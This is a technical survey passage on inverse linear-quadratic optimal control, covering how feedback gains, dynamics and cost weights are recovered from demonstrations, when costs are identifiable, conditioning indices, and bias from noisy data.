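In an LQR problem with running cost xᵀQx + uᵀRu and terminal cost xᵀHx, the value function is quadratic, V_k(x) = xᵀP_k x. Bellman's equation then becomes the Riccati equation, which runs backwards from P_N = H:

K_k = (R + BᵀP_{k+1}B)⁻¹ BᵀP_{k+1}A,

P_k = Q + AᵀP_{k+1}A − AᵀP_{k+1}B K_k.

In the forward problem these equations are nonlinear, because K_k depends on P_{k+1}. In the inverse problem K_k is a known matrix from stage one, and rearranging gives

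R K_k = BᵀP_{k+1}(A − BK_k),

P_k = Q + K_kᵀRK_k + (A − BK_k)ᵀP_{k+1}(A − BK_k).

Both equations are linear in the unknowns Q, R and P. The analyst also requires Q and H to be positive semidefinite and R to be positive definite, and adds a rule that fixes the scale. Conditions that require a matrix with entries linear in the unknowns to be positive semidefinite are called linear matrix inequalities, and a semidefinite program can solve them. For an infinite horizon, the analyst drops the step indices and keeps one K and one P.

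In the two-step example P_2 = q, so the last gain is K_1 = q/(1 + q), which gives q = K_1/(1 − K_1). If the true gain is 0.5, then q = 1, but an estimate of 0.55 gives q = 1.22, so a 10% error in the gain becomes a 22% error in the cost. The error grows more for an expert who cares more about distance. If q = 9, the true gain is 0.9, and an estimate 10% too high is 0.99, which gives q = 99. When the gain is close to 1, large differences in the cost hardly change the behaviour, so the behaviour reveals little about the cost.

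### From Kalman to semidefinite programs

Kalman's 1964 paper answered the stage-two question for a single control and an infinite horizon in continuous time. Under technical conditions, a stabilising gain is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when

|1 + K(iωI − A)⁻¹B| ≥ 1 at every frequency ω.

The feedback must not amplify disturbances to the control at any frequency. This test is awkward to use when there are several controls.

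Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues replaced it with matrix inequalities in their 1994 textbook *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*. Given A, B and K, the analyst looks for Q, R and P that satisfy the continuous-time counterparts of the two linear equations,

(A − BK)ᵀP + P(A − BK) + Q + KᵀRK = 0 and BᵀP = RK,

together with the sign conditions. A further inequality ensures that any motion that does not die out by itself adds to the cost. This form handles any number of controls, and a solver either finds a cost or establishes that none exists.

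The second outcome is common with real data, because a gain estimated from noisy recordings may not be optimal for any cost, even if the true gain is. Priess and colleagues (2015) faced this problem in *Solutions to the Inverse LQR Problem With Application to Biological Systems Analysis*, which studied what people try to achieve when balancing on a moving seat. They used the matrix inequalities when these had a solution, and otherwise a gradient search for the cost whose optimal gain was closest to the estimate. The gradient search always returns an answer, but its problem is not convex, so it can end in a local minimum.

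Nguyen and Dao (2026), in *Data-Driven Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Linear Systems with Model Uncertainty*, keep the problem convex for infinite-horizon, discrete-time systems. The analyst picks R, then chooses Q and P to minimise a weighted sum of the squared violations of the two linear equations. This is a residual method applied to the estimated gain. They then reduce the problem to P alone, but the matrix inequality they print for this step has the wrong sign, which forces Q to be negative semidefinite.

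### Gains that no cost explains

Stage two can fail even without noise. For the dynamics of the two-step example, x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k, and the cost qx² + u² summed over an infinite horizon, the equations give q = K²/(1 − K), so every gain K between 0 and 1 is optimal for some positive q. A gain of 1.2 also brings the object to rest, overshooting the target by less each time, but no non-negative q makes it optimal.

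Nguyen and Dao add a cross term, which multiplies state and control, so that the cost can represent every stabilising gain. But a cross term also allows the cost (u + 1.2x)², which only restates the expert's rule, u = −1.2x. Finding a cost with a cross term that fits is therefore no evidence that the expert was optimising anything.

The expert who dawdles and then rushes has gains of 0.2 and 0.75. Without the cross term, these gains require a running weight of q = −0.5, even if the terminal weight can differ from q. This is the same negative weight that the recovery matrix gave. Because q must be non-negative, the analyst learns that the assumed problem is wrong.

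For several controls, Cao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator*, give a quick preliminary check in continuous time. With the sign convention u = −Kx, the matrix K(t)B must have m independent real eigenvectors, no negative eigenvalues, and the same rank as K(t). These conditions ensure that some R and P fit at each moment, but not that the same R fits at every moment or that Q is constant.

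### What a finite horizon adds

A gain that changes over time supplies more equations than a constant one, so it can determine more weights. In the two-step example, suppose the terminal weight h and q are both unknown. The last gain gives h = 1. The first gain gives P_1 = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and since P_1 = q + h/(1 + h), q is 1. An analyst who wrongly assumed an infinite horizon would fit a single gain of 0.586 to both moves and get q = 0.83.

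The variation can even reveal the dynamics. Suppose that the analyst knows only that x_{k+1} = ax_k + bu_k. The object goes from 10 to 4 and then from 4 to 2, so the state shrinks by factors of 0.4 and 0.5, and

a − 0.6b = 0.4 and a − 0.5b = 0.5.

Subtracting gives b = 1 and then a = 1. With a constant gain there would be only one equation. For example, if the gain is 0.5 and the state halves at every step, a = 1 and b = 1 fit with q = 0.5, but a = 1.5 and b = 2 also fit, with q = 0.125. Yu, Feng and colleagues, who work with an infinite horizon and unknown dynamics, accept this ambiguity. Their algorithm searches for any combination of dynamics and cost that reproduces the behaviour, and they guarantee convergence to the set of such combinations, not to the true values.

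The extra information is sensitive to measurement error, however. If the analyst misreads the second control as −2.2, the second gain becomes 0.55, and the equations give b = 2 and a = 1.6. This 10% error in one gain doubles b because the two gains differ by only 0.1.

Long horizons do not help much either, because the gain changes mainly near the end. In a ten-step version of the example with q = 1, the first seven gains are within 0.001 of 0.618, and most of the variation is in the last two steps. If the recording stops before those steps, the gains are nearly indistinguishable from those of an infinite-horizon problem.

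### Recovering the cost when the dynamics are known

Cao and colleagues study the finite-horizon problem in continuous time, with A and B known and the gain K(t) given exactly. Earlier work mostly took R as known, often as the identity matrix, and assumed that the system was controllable, meaning the controls can steer the state anywhere. Cao and colleagues drop both assumptions, but each of their results still requires at least one of Q, R and the terminal matrix H to be known.

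**Q and H known, R unknown.** Once K(t) is known, the Riccati equation becomes linear and no longer contains R:

−Ṗ = AᵀP + P(A − BK) + Q, with P(T) = H.

The analyst solves it backwards for P(t) and then finds R from RK(t) = BᵀP(t). The solution is unique exactly when the rows of K(t) are linearly independent over the horizon, and is then

R = (∫ K Kᵀ dt)⁻¹ ∫ K P B dt.

This requires B to have full column rank. For example, if two controls have the same effect on the system, the behaviour does not determine every entry of R.

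The analyst often doesn't need the whole gain trajectory, because one moment at which K has full rank is enough. If only H is known, the analyst can use the final moment, where RK(T) = BᵀH. This determines R if H is positive definite and B has full column rank. Similarly, in the two-step example, if h = 1 is known and the control weight r is not, the last gain gives 0.5r = 0.5, so r = 1 without any information about q.

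If R and H are known, Q is unique when the system is controllable. The same holds for H when R and Q are known. When the system is not controllable, the expert cannot influence part of the state, so a cost on that part can leave the behaviour unchanged. For this case, Cao and colleagues describe all the solutions with a linear matrix inequality. The solution can still be unique, because the requirement that Q be positive semidefinite may exclude every alternative. They also prove that, when only R is known, Q and H are both unique if the system is controllable and a further matrix has full column rank.

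These results establish what an exact gain can determine, but the explicit formulas for Q and H are poorly suited to data because they contain derivatives of K(t) up to order n². For a system with four states, the formulas would require the sixteenth derivative of the gain, which nobody can estimate from noisy recordings. The paper has no experiments.

### Recovering the dynamics and the cost together

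*Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse LQR with Unknown Dynamics* (Yu, Ni and Jiang, 2026) presents a full method that uses the gain's variation to recover A, B, Q, R and H from noisy recordings. It also gives a number for each stage that measures how well the data support that stage.

The assumptions are strong. The expert must be exactly optimal for a linear system with a quadratic cost and a known horizon, the analyst must measure every state and control, and the demonstrations must start from n independent states. B must have full column rank, and the trace of R must equal m to set the scale. The terminal cost must be a known multiple of the state cost, H = αQ.

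The last assumption removes an ambiguity that no amount of data can resolve. When there are fewer controls than states, some nonzero positive semidefinite matrix S satisfies SB = 0. Adding τ(AᵀS + SA) to Q and subtracting τS from H changes the total cost only by a constant, so the behaviour stays the same. This is the kind of telescoping cost that HJB methods have to exclude. Fixing α usually rules it out, but the analyst has to know α. Yu, Ni and Jiang point out that engineers often choose such a terminal cost when they design controllers. It is harder to see how an analyst would know α for a human expert, except perhaps when there is no terminal cost, so that α is zero.

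The method has four steps.

1. Smooth each recording by averaging neighbouring samples, and regress the controls on the states at each sampling time to get K(t).
2. Estimate the closed-loop matrix A_c(t), which satisfies ẋ = A_c(t)x, from the change in the state over a short window. Combining a full window with a half window cancels the largest discretisation error and avoids numerical differentiation.
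3. Separate A and B using A_c(t) = A − BK(t). With ΔA_c and ΔK for the deviations from the time averages, B = −(∫ΔA_c ΔKᵀ dt)(∫ΔK ΔKᵀ dt)⁻¹, and A follows from the averages.
4. Find Q and R with a semidefinite program that minimises the squared residual BᵀP − RK over the horizon. P comes from a linear equation, so the program never solves a forward problem.

In step 3 the analyst does with matrices what the subtraction in the two-step example did with two numbers.

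### The three conditioning indices

Each index is zero when its stage has no unique answer and small when the answer is sensitive to errors.

- **c_X, for the gain.** This is the smallest eigenvalue of X(t)X(t)ᵀ over the horizon, where X(t) contains the states of all demonstrations at time t. It is small when the demonstrations look alike.
- **c_AB, for the dynamics.** This is the smallest eigenvalue of ∫ΔK ΔKᵀ dt. It is positive exactly when A_c(t) and K(t) determine A and B. With several controls, the gain has to vary in every control direction. In the two-step example the gains deviate from their average by 0.05 each, and the corresponding sum of squares is only 0.005.
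- **c_QRH, for the cost.** This is the smallest residual that a change of size one in Q and R can produce while the trace of R stays fixed. If it is positive, only one cost fits. If Q is positive definite, the converse also holds.

The error bounds follow the same order. The error in the gain is at most the measurement error after smoothing, times factors that grow like 1/c_X². The error in B has c_AB minus the estimation error of ∫ΔK ΔKᵀ dt in the denominator. For the cost, the bound is

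error in (Q, R) ≤ 2e/(c_QRH − δ),

where δ is the error in the matrix that maps cost weights to residuals, and e is the residual this error creates at the true cost. Each bound applies only while the error is smaller than the index.

The bounds are more useful for diagnosis than for computing a margin of error, because their constants grow exponentially with the horizon length. Yu, Ni and Jiang also prove that all the estimates converge to the true values as the smoothing error and the window shrink, provided the smoothing error shrinks faster. The proof relies on sampling each trajectory more densely, and adding demonstrations alone does not satisfy its conditions.

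### What the experiments found

All the experiments are simulations with exactly optimal experts, the correct α and Gaussian measurement noise. The first system has two masses connected by springs and dampers, with four states and two forces, and is observed for two seconds. At a noise level of about 3% of the signal, the squared error in the cost matrices fell from 0.064 with 30 demonstrations to 0.016 with 1,000. The error itself therefore halved, from about 10% to about 5% of the size of the matrices. Averaging independent noise would have reduced it almost sixfold, so smoothing and discretisation probably account for much of the remaining error.

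They then compared their method with one that differs only in fitting ẋ = Ax + Bu by ordinary least squares. The table gives median squared errors over 30 trials.

| Test | Quantity | Yu, Ni and Jiang | Ordinary least squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six masses, 1,200 demonstrations, 10% noise | Dynamics | 0.036 | 0.077 |
| | Cost | 0.055 | 0.155 |
| Random four-state system, 16 demonstrations, 3% noise | Dynamics | 0.079 | 0.390 |
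| | Cost | 0.059 | 0.334 |
| | Trajectory mismatch | 0.0012 | 0.122 |

The improvement is large, especially in the reproduced trajectories. Yu, Ni and Jiang attribute it partly to the information in the gain's variation, which they say the baseline does not exploit. This explanation is doubtful because the baseline depends on the same variation. If the gain were constant, u would be a fixed linear function of x, and ordinary least squares could not separate A from B. The comparison shows that their estimator is more robust to noise.

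A final experiment tested the indices as warnings of failure. When the analyst saw only the first 0.2 seconds of a four-second plan, with eight demonstrations that started close to the target, c_AB fell to 0.005 and c_QRH to nearly zero, and the squared error in the dynamics rose to 2.0. In another case, the cost stage used only the first 3% of the horizon. The dynamics estimate was still accurate, with an error of 0.066, but c_QRH was 0.056 and the cost estimate was poor. An analyst could therefore use the indices to identify which stage had failed and decide what data to collect next.

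In practice, the analyst computes the indices from estimates. Noise makes the estimated gain fluctuate even when the true gain is constant, which raises the estimated c_AB. A small value is therefore a reliable warning, but a moderate one is reassuring only if it clearly exceeds what noise alone would produce.

### Which methods work in two stages

Some inverse optimal control methods first compute a feedback gain and then solve linear matrix inequalities. Molloy and colleagues describe this procedure as an infinite-horizon method that relies entirely on linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. Cao and colleagues, and Yu, Ni and Jiang, show that it also works over a finite horizon, but still only with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ghanem, Howell and colleagues, 2025), which cites Molloy and colleagues, describes the procedure as typical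 of finite-horizon methods based on the KKT conditions, Pontryagin's principle and the HJB equation, but most of those methods do not work this way.

KKT and Pontryagin residual methods estimate the weights and the multipliers in one step and never compute a gain. In the unicycle model of walking, for instance, there was no gain matrix to estimate. The polynomial HJB method is also a single program. (Jabbari Asl and Uchibe's HJB algorithm does have two parts, but the first already estimates part of the cost.)

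The confusion is understandable, because all three sets of conditions lead to the Riccati equation when the problem is linear-quadratic. But a reader who accepts the two-stage description would conclude that KKT and Pontryagin methods cannot handle nonlinear dynamics, when this is one of their main uses.

### Why the pipeline does not carry over to nonlinear systems

For a nonlinear system, the optimal control is generally a nonlinear function of the state, so stage one has to estimate a whole function, and can do so only at states the expert visited. Stage two no longer has a finite set of unknowns. In an LQR problem, the matrix P describes the value function everywhere, so the analyst can verify that a gain is optimal using a few matrix equations. Without this structure, the analyst has to return to the HJB equation.

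A control limit can lead stage two to recover the wrong cost. If the expert in the two-step example can move at most 5 units at a time, the controls are −5 and −2.5, and both estimated gains are 0.5. Stage two then returns h = 1 and q = 0.5, although the true q is 1. The regression fits perfectly, so the analyst can't tell from the fit that the first control was at its limit.

Linearising around a demonstration helps only partly. Close to an optimal trajectory, small deviations follow a time-varying linear feedback law, and the analyst could estimate its gains from many demonstrations that stay near the same path. But the cost matrices in the corresponding LQR problem combine the curvature of the cost with the curvature of the dynamics, the latter weighted by the unknown costates. These matrices change along the path and usually include a cross term, so the constant Q and R of the standard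 pipeline no longer describe them.

Linear behaviour can be optimal for a cost that is not quadratic. For ẋ = u with running cost x⁴ + u⁴ over an infinite horizon, the optimal control is u = −0.76x. A two-stage pipeline would estimate this gain correctly and return the cost 0.58x² + u², which produces the same behaviour. The demonstrations cannot distinguish the two costs, even though their optimal controls would differ if, for example, the dynamics changed to ẋ = x + u.

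## When the data determine the cost, and when they do not

Even perfect demonstrations can fit more than one cost, for three reasons. The scale of a cost never affects behaviour, so the analyst has to fix it by convention. Two costs that differ by more than scale can also lead to the same policy, and then no recording of the same task can distinguish them. The third reason, and the only one that more demonstrations can address, is that the demonstrations may visit too few states to determine even the policy.

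The simplest uninformative demonstration is an expert at rest on the target, where every optimality equation reads 0 = 0.

Town, Morrison and Kamalapurkar (2022), in *Nonuniqueness and Convergence to Equivalent Solutions in Observer-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a cost an equivalent solution if it differs from the expert's but leads to the same feedback matrix. Such costs can arise when a system splits into independent parts. Suppose the expert moves two objects, each with its own control, and the cost adds up q_1x_1² + r_1u_1² for the first and q_2x_2² + r_2u_2² for the second. We can recover q_1/r_1 and q_2/r_2 from the behaviour, but not how much the expert cares about one object relative to the other. Town and colleagues point out that linearised aircraft models split this way, into longitudinal and lateral motion. If the cost splits too, we cannot tell from a recording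 whether the pilot cares more about altitude or heading.

### Persistent excitation

Persistent excitation is the requirement that the data vary enough to determine the unknowns. To estimate a constant gain K, as in the two-stage pipeline, the analyst needs n linearly independent recorded states. With fewer, K can change in the directions those states do not span without affecting any recorded control. In the example with two objects, a recording in which the second object never leaves its target provides no information about q_2/r_2.

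System identification, which estimates models of dynamics from data, uses a stronger condition. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems* (2026) stacks several consecutive inputs and outputs into each column of a matrix W with N columns. The smallest eigenvalue of WWᵀ/N must stay above a positive constant, so no fixed linear combination of the signals can always be zero. If an expert follows u = −Kx without error and we measure the states exactly, the data violate this condition because u + Kx is always zero. The analyst doesn't need the condition when the dynamics are known, but otherwise needs demonstrations in which the gain changes or a separate exploratory recording.

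Some methods need more than n independent states. Town and colleagues use the HJB equation, which has the form xᵀMx = 0 along the recorded path, and they need enough states to conclude that the symmetric matrix M is zero. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) determine a gain, but x_1x_2 is zero at both, so a third state such as (1, 1) is necessary. In general, the method needs n(n + 1)/2 suitable states, which is 21 for a system with six state variables.

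Random starting points usually provide enough variation. *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States* (2024) gives an excitation condition that the analyst can check from the data, and shows that Gaussian starting states satisfy it with probability one. A single long recording is less reliable because a good expert soon brings the system close to the target, after which the states are small and noise easily hides the differences between them.

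Identifiability depends on the assumed class of costs as well as on excitation, which is a property of the data. Data that determine the policy perfectly may still be consistent with more than one cost.

### Uniqueness over a finite horizon

*Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (Zhang, Umenberger and Hu, 2018) gives conditions under which the gains of a finite-horizon LQR expert determine the state cost Q. The result assumes that the dynamics are known and controllable, A is invertible, and B has full column rank. It also assumes that the control cost R is the identity matrix, there is no terminal cost, and the expert makes at least n + 1 moves.

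The proof supposes that Q and Q + ΔQ lead to the same gains, and shows that ΔQ must be zero. Let ΔP_k be the resulting difference between the two value matrices at step k. With R = I, the equation for the gain is

K_k = BᵀP_{k+1}(A − BK_k).

The matrix A − BK_k is invertible when A is, so the gain determines BᵀP_{k+1}. Both costs must agree on it, and therefore BᵀΔP_k = 0 at every step from 1 to N. Subtracting one Riccati equation from the other leaves

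ΔP_k = ΔQ + AᵀΔP_{k+1}A, with ΔP_N = 0.

We work backwards, starting from ΔP_{N−1} = ΔQ, which gives BᵀΔQ = 0. One step earlier, ΔP_{N−2} = ΔQ + AᵀΔQA, which gives BᵀAᵀΔQ = 0. After n steps, ΔQ is orthogonal to the columns of B, AB, …, A^{n−1}B. Controllability means these columns span the state space, so ΔQ = 0.

Each gain further from the end thus reveals the cost in directions that the control needs one more step to reach. There is no terminal cost here, so the best final control is zero and the last gain reveals nothing about the cost. The theorem therefore requires n + 1 moves rather than n.

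To obtain the gains from data, Zhang and colleagues require n demonstrations whose second-to-last states are linearly independent. With exact data, this is equivalent to having linearly independent starting states, because each A − BK_k is invertible. In practice, it is safer to check the starting states, since all the demonstrations may be close to the target by the end of a long task.

One demonstration can be enough to determine Q if the analyst solves for it directly. A recording with N moves gives m(N − 1) useful linear equations, where m is the number of controls, for the n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries of the symmetric n × n matrix Q. Zhang and colleagues object to estimating every gain separately because this adds unknowns with each move and ignores that all the gains come from the same Q.

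If these equations have full rank, Q is unique. (A similar rank test applies to the recovery matrix for nonlinear systems.) Q can be unique even without full rank, because it must also be positive semidefinite. In an example with three states, one control and a single recording, the rank was one short, but every other solution had a negative eigenvalue. This can happen only if the true Q is singular, so that some direction in the state space has zero cost. If the true Q is positive definite, it stays so after a small enough change in the undetermined direction, so uniqueness requires full rank.

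*Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (Zhang and Ringh, 2022) extends the uniqueness result to costs that reward some states instead of penalising them. It also allows a linear term qᵀx, a constant drift, random disturbances and demonstrations of different lengths. R is again the identity. The terminal weight equals Q, so the last gain depends on Q and n moves are enough. The longest horizon must be known and occur with positive probability, and the starting state must be able to lie in any direction from the origin. The proof that Q is unique is the same as before, and a similar backward argument proves that q is unique.

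If the cost includes rewards, the forward problem may have no solution. In the two-step example, a distance weight of −0.2 gives a finite optimum, where the expert moves away from the target. With the same weight and three steps, the expert can lower the cost without limit by moving further away. Zhang and Ringh prove that if the problem has a solution for the longest horizon, it has one for every shorter horizon, so the analyst only needs to check the longest.

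The linear term often describes a target other than zero. In the 2024 tracking paper, the data determine an unknown target state if it lies in the range of Q. If the expert puts no weight on a coordinate, the demonstrations give no information about its target value.

These theorems depend on knowing both R and the form of the terminal cost. With a single control, setting R = I only fixes the scale, but with several it is a substantive assumption. For the two independent objects, it removes the ambiguity between them by assuming r_1 = r_2. If the terminal cost is free, uniqueness generally fails when there are fewer controls than states, as Yu, Ni and Jiang showed for continuous time. *Inferring System and Optimal Control Parameters of Closed-Loop Systems from Partial Observations* (2025) also sets the terminal weight equal to Q, and uses this condition to identify more parameters than an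 infinite horizon allows.

### One gain, many costs

Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, study an expert who minimises the average cost per step over an infinite horizon, with random disturbances. Here the cost is usually not identifiable, even when R is known. One of their examples can be read as a trolley with speed v and position p:

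v_{k+1} = v_k + u_k, p_{k+1} = p_k + v_k.

The expert's running cost is p² + u², and the optimal control is approximately u = −1.25v − 0.48p. Now add c(v² + 2vp) to the running cost, for any c between 0 and 1. Without disturbances, the extra term at step k is

c[(p_k + v_k)² − p_k²] = c(p_{k+1}² − p_k²).

This is a telescoping cost, like those that HJB methods have to exclude. Over N steps it adds up to c(p_N² − p_0²), and its average goes to zero as N grows, provided the trolley stays within bounds. (Disturbances add a constant to the average, which no control can change.) All these costs therefore have the same optimal gain, and nobody could tell them apart from the expert's behaviour over an infinite horizon. For example, when c = 1, the running cost is p_{k+1}² + u_k², which penalises the expert for the next position instead of the present one.

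Over a finite horizon with a fixed terminal cost, the extra total still contains c·p_N², which the controls can change, so the costs lead to different gains. However, the conditioning indices may show that the difference is too small to measure.

Zhang and Ringh prove that, under standard assumptions, a second state cost shares the gain exactly when there are nonzero symmetric matrices ΔP and ΔQ with

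BᵀΔP = 0 and ΔQ = ΔP − AᵀΔPA,

and both P + ΔP and Q + ΔQ are positive semidefinite. With as many independent controls as states, BᵀΔP = 0 forces ΔP to be zero, so Q is always unique. With fewer controls than states, no positive definite Q is identifiable. The matrix ΔP has (n − m)(n − m + 1)/2 free entries, so for six states and two controls there are ten independent ways to change the 21 entries of Q without affecting the behaviour.

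An algorithm that assumes a unique cost can fail when several costs fit the data. One online method stores a selection of past measurements and inverts a matrix built from them, which is singular in this case. Town and colleagues modified the method to avoid the inverse. Their version converges to one of the equivalent solutions or, if only one cost fits, to the true cost up to scale. The modification resembles ridge regression, which stabilises an estimate but adds some bias, except that here the bias disappears when the data are noise-free and sufficiently varied.

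### Experts who replan at every step

In *Characterizing Identifiability and Generalization for Inverse Receding-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Regulator Problems*, Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil (2026) analyse receding-horizon experts, who carry out only the first control of each plan. They assume that the dynamics and the planning horizon T are known, and allow the cost to contain linear as well as quadratic terms. Every plan has the same length, so the expert always follows the same rule, u = Mx + b. The expert never applies the later gains in each plan, which helped to determine the cost in the finite-horizon theorems.

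This limits the number of cost parameters p that the analyst can recover. K observed actions contain Km numbers, and the rule itself contains only m(n + 1), so unique recovery requires

p ≤ Km and p ≤ m(n + 1).

Without linear terms, b is zero and the second limit falls to mn. The trolley has two states and one control, so its rule contains two numbers, but Q has three distinct entries. A replanning expert can therefore never reveal all of Q, however long the recording, but an expert who follows one plan of at least three moves can reveal it, given suitable starting states.

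Meeting these limits is necessary but not sufficient for the data to determine the cost. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil give an exact test that treats the unobserved later actions of each plan as extra unknowns, which turns the optimality conditions into polynomial equations. If these have finitely many solutions, a numerical solver can list them all, and the cost is identifiable if only one is admissible. In the two-step example, the replanning expert covers 60% of the remaining distance at each step, so the states are 10, 4, 1.6 and so on. The distance weight then satisfies q² + 0.5q − 1.5 = 0, which has solutions 1 and −1.5, and the sign condition excludes −1.5. This result depends on knowing that the expert plans two steps ahead (T = 2). The same behaviour would give q = 1.5 for an expert who plans one step ahead and q = 0.9 for one with an infinite horizon.

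The same analysis shows which new observations are useful. The affine hull of two states is the line through them, and that of three states not on one line is the plane through them. Two rules of the form Mx + b that agree at some states must agree on their whole affine hull. All costs that reproduce the observed actions therefore predict the same actions there, and a further exact observation from the hull adds no information. Once the data contain n + 1 states whose hull is the whole space, nothing more can be learned about the cost. (Noisy observations are still worth repeating, because averaging reduces the noise.)

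Outside the hull, the prediction error at a state x is at most

‖M̂ − M‖ · (distance from x to the hull),

where M̂ is the gain for the recovered cost and M is the expert's. The analyst doesn't know M, so this is a statement about how quickly predictions can deteriorate and not an error bar.

If only the linear terms are unknown, M is known and a single observation determines b, so predictions are exact everywhere. But b does not determine the linear terms on the state and on the control separately, because an expert who prefers a different target and one who prefers a constant push in one direction can have the same b.

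The experiment used a system with two states and one control. The expert planned ten steps ahead. The analyst saw eight state-action pairs from one run and knew R but not Q. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil then shortened the planning horizon and predicted the expert's actions in 1,000 new states. They compared their method with an inverse LQR method that wrongly treats the run as a single plan, and with a least-squares fit of the gain. The table gives the mean absolute errors. The noise had a standard deviation of 5% of the typical action.

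| Method | Horizon 4 | Horizon 2 | Horizon 4, noisy | Horizon 2, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse receding-horizon LQR | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| Inverse LQR, single plan | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Fitted gain | 0.70 | 1.86 | 0.68 | 1.84 |

Both methods that recover a cost did much better than the fitted gain, which cannot adapt to a new horizon. But the cost is not identifiable here, because Q has three unknown entries and the rule contains only two numbers. Many costs fit the exact data perfectly, and they can produce different behaviour at horizons 4 and 2. The errors of 0.16 and 0.38 therefore depend partly on which of these costs the optimiser found.

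This may also explain why noise more than halved the error of the single-plan method at horizon 2. Jin, Li and Fridovich-Keil say that noise masks the mismatch between the planning models. That could make the two methods harder to distinguish, but it doesn't explain why the wrong model became more accurate. Perhaps the noise moved the estimate to a cost that happened to give a smaller error.

### Does it matter whether the cost is the true one?

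Predicting an expert in the same setting does not require identifying the expert's true cost. Zhang and Ringh (2023) argue that the right feedback gain is enough for this purpose, and that nothing more is possible anyway when the cost is not identifiable. They still recover a cost, because knowing that the gain comes from an LQR problem should make the estimate of the gain more accurate.

*Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems* also leaves identifiability to later work. It notes that never acting is optimal under both the cost u² and the cost u⁴, and requires only that the recovered cost explain the demonstrations. It gives the usual reason for estimating a cost, which is that a policy computed from the cost works better when conditions change than a fitted policy does.

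This argument needs some care, because a cost that explains the old behaviour may be wrong about the new one. Consider again the two costs for the trolley, p_k² + u_k² and p_{k+1}² + u_k², which have the same gain over an infinite horizon. How well they transfer depends on what changes:

- **New limits on the controls, speed or position.** Without disturbances, the two totals still differ only by a constant for every motion that ends at rest on the target. Both costs give the same optimal behaviour, while the old gain may violate the limits.
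- **Stronger or weaker controls.** The extra term still telescopes, so both costs again give the same new gain. The old gain would generally no longer be optimal.
- **A different relation between speed and position.** If each unit of speed moves the trolley only half as far, (p + v)² is no longer the square of the next position, and the costs lead to different gains.
- **A shorter horizon.** Suppose that the expert replans with T = 1 and pays for the state after the move. From p = 10 and v = 0, the cost p² + u² recommends doing nothing, because the control cannot affect the position in one step. The cost (p + v)² + u² recommends u = −5.

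So an equivalent cost can predict behaviour as well as the true one after some changes and badly after others. The relative weight of the two independent objects has no effect on behaviour until something connects them, such as a shared limit on total control effort. The weight then determines which object the expert moves first. Before transferring a recovered cost, an analyst can compute the behaviour in the new setting for several costs that fit the data equally well. If the results differ, the demonstrations do not determine what the expert would do there.

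Recovering the true cost matters most when the weights themselves are the result, as in the study of seated balance by Priess and colleagues. Reproducing the movement is not enough in such a study, because an equivalent cost could produce the same movement but imply different aims.

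## Noisy and suboptimal demonstrations

Errors in the recordings can make the recovered cost wrong, even if perfect data would determine the cost correctly. With many demonstrations, some of the error averages out, but part of it usually remains in residual methods.

### Why more data does not remove the error

The coefficients in a residual method's equations are recorded states and controls, so measurement errors change the equations themselves. Take the two-step example with the costate recursion enforced:

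u_1 + q x_2 = 0 and u_0 + q(x_1 + x_2) = 0.

Suppose that a sensor reads x_2 too high by s or too low by s, equally often, and everything else is exact. The coefficients of q are then 2 ± s and 6 ± s. Least squares over many recordings divides the average of 2(2 ± s) + 6(6 ± s), which is 40, by the average of (2 ± s)² + (6 ± s)², which is 40 + 2s². The estimate therefore tends to

q = 40/(40 + 2s²).

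With s = 2 this is 0.83, although the true value is 1. The errors cancel in the first average but not in the second, where they are squared. More recordings would only bring the estimate closer to 0.83. Statisticians call this an errors-in-variables problem.

Errors in the controls can do more damage. Suppose each recorded control has an independent error of variance σ², and the analyst computes the states from x_0 and these controls. The average squared residual is then

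40(q − 1)² + σ²(7q² + 6q + 2).

As in the HJB example with noisy controls, the noise term grows with q and lowers the estimate. The minimum moves to q = (40 − 3σ²)/(40 + 7σ²), which is 0.79 for σ = 1. Lowering q reduces the residual by making the equations less sensitive to noise, even though the predicted behaviour gets worse. A bilevel method avoids this bias, and its estimate tends to 1 because the recorded controls average −6 and −2.

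In this example all the recordings start from the same state, so the analyst could also average them before computing the residual, as Puydupin-Jamin and colleagues did. Averaging doesn't work for a single recording or for demonstrations that start from different states.

Two-stage pipelines have the same problem when the states are noisy. If the analyst records x_1 = 4 with an error of ±2, the estimated last gain tends to 0.4 instead of 0.5, and q comes out as 0.67. Noise in the controls alone does not bias this regression, because the controls are what it predicts.

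### The inconsistency proof

Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, proved that the KKT method has this problem in general. In their setting, a decision-maker receives a known input and solves a convex optimisation problem. The analyst records the decision with noise, which has mean zero and finite variance and is independent of the input and the true decision. For a control problem, the input could be the starting state and the decision could be the whole trajectory.

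They distinguish two kinds of consistency. As data accumulate, an estimation-consistent estimator converges to the true parameters, and a risk-consistent estimator's predictions become as good as the assumed model allows. Risk consistency is a sensible goal even when the model is wrong. They prove that neither the KKT method of Keshavarz and colleagues nor a similar method based on variational inequalities has either property. The result for the KKT method holds even when noise-free data would determine the parameters.

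Convexity and identifiability therefore do not guarantee consistency, though the KKT method does work on some problems. If the decision-maker minimises (x − θ)², for instance, the residual is 2(x − θ), and the least-squares estimate of θ is the average recorded decision, which is correct. Aswani and colleagues attribute the failures to a mismatch in units between the residual, which measures suboptimality in terms of the objective and the constraints, and the noise, which shifts the decision itself. They expect this mismatch to matter most in problems with constraints.

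Their consistent alternative minimises the average squared distance between each recorded decision and the nearest optimal one. They prove that this bilevel problem is NP-hard even though the forward problem is convex. Without noise, the inverse problem can be solved in polynomial time. One of their two algorithms searches through parameter values and is practical for up to four or five parameters. The other uses nonparametric statistics and is faster.

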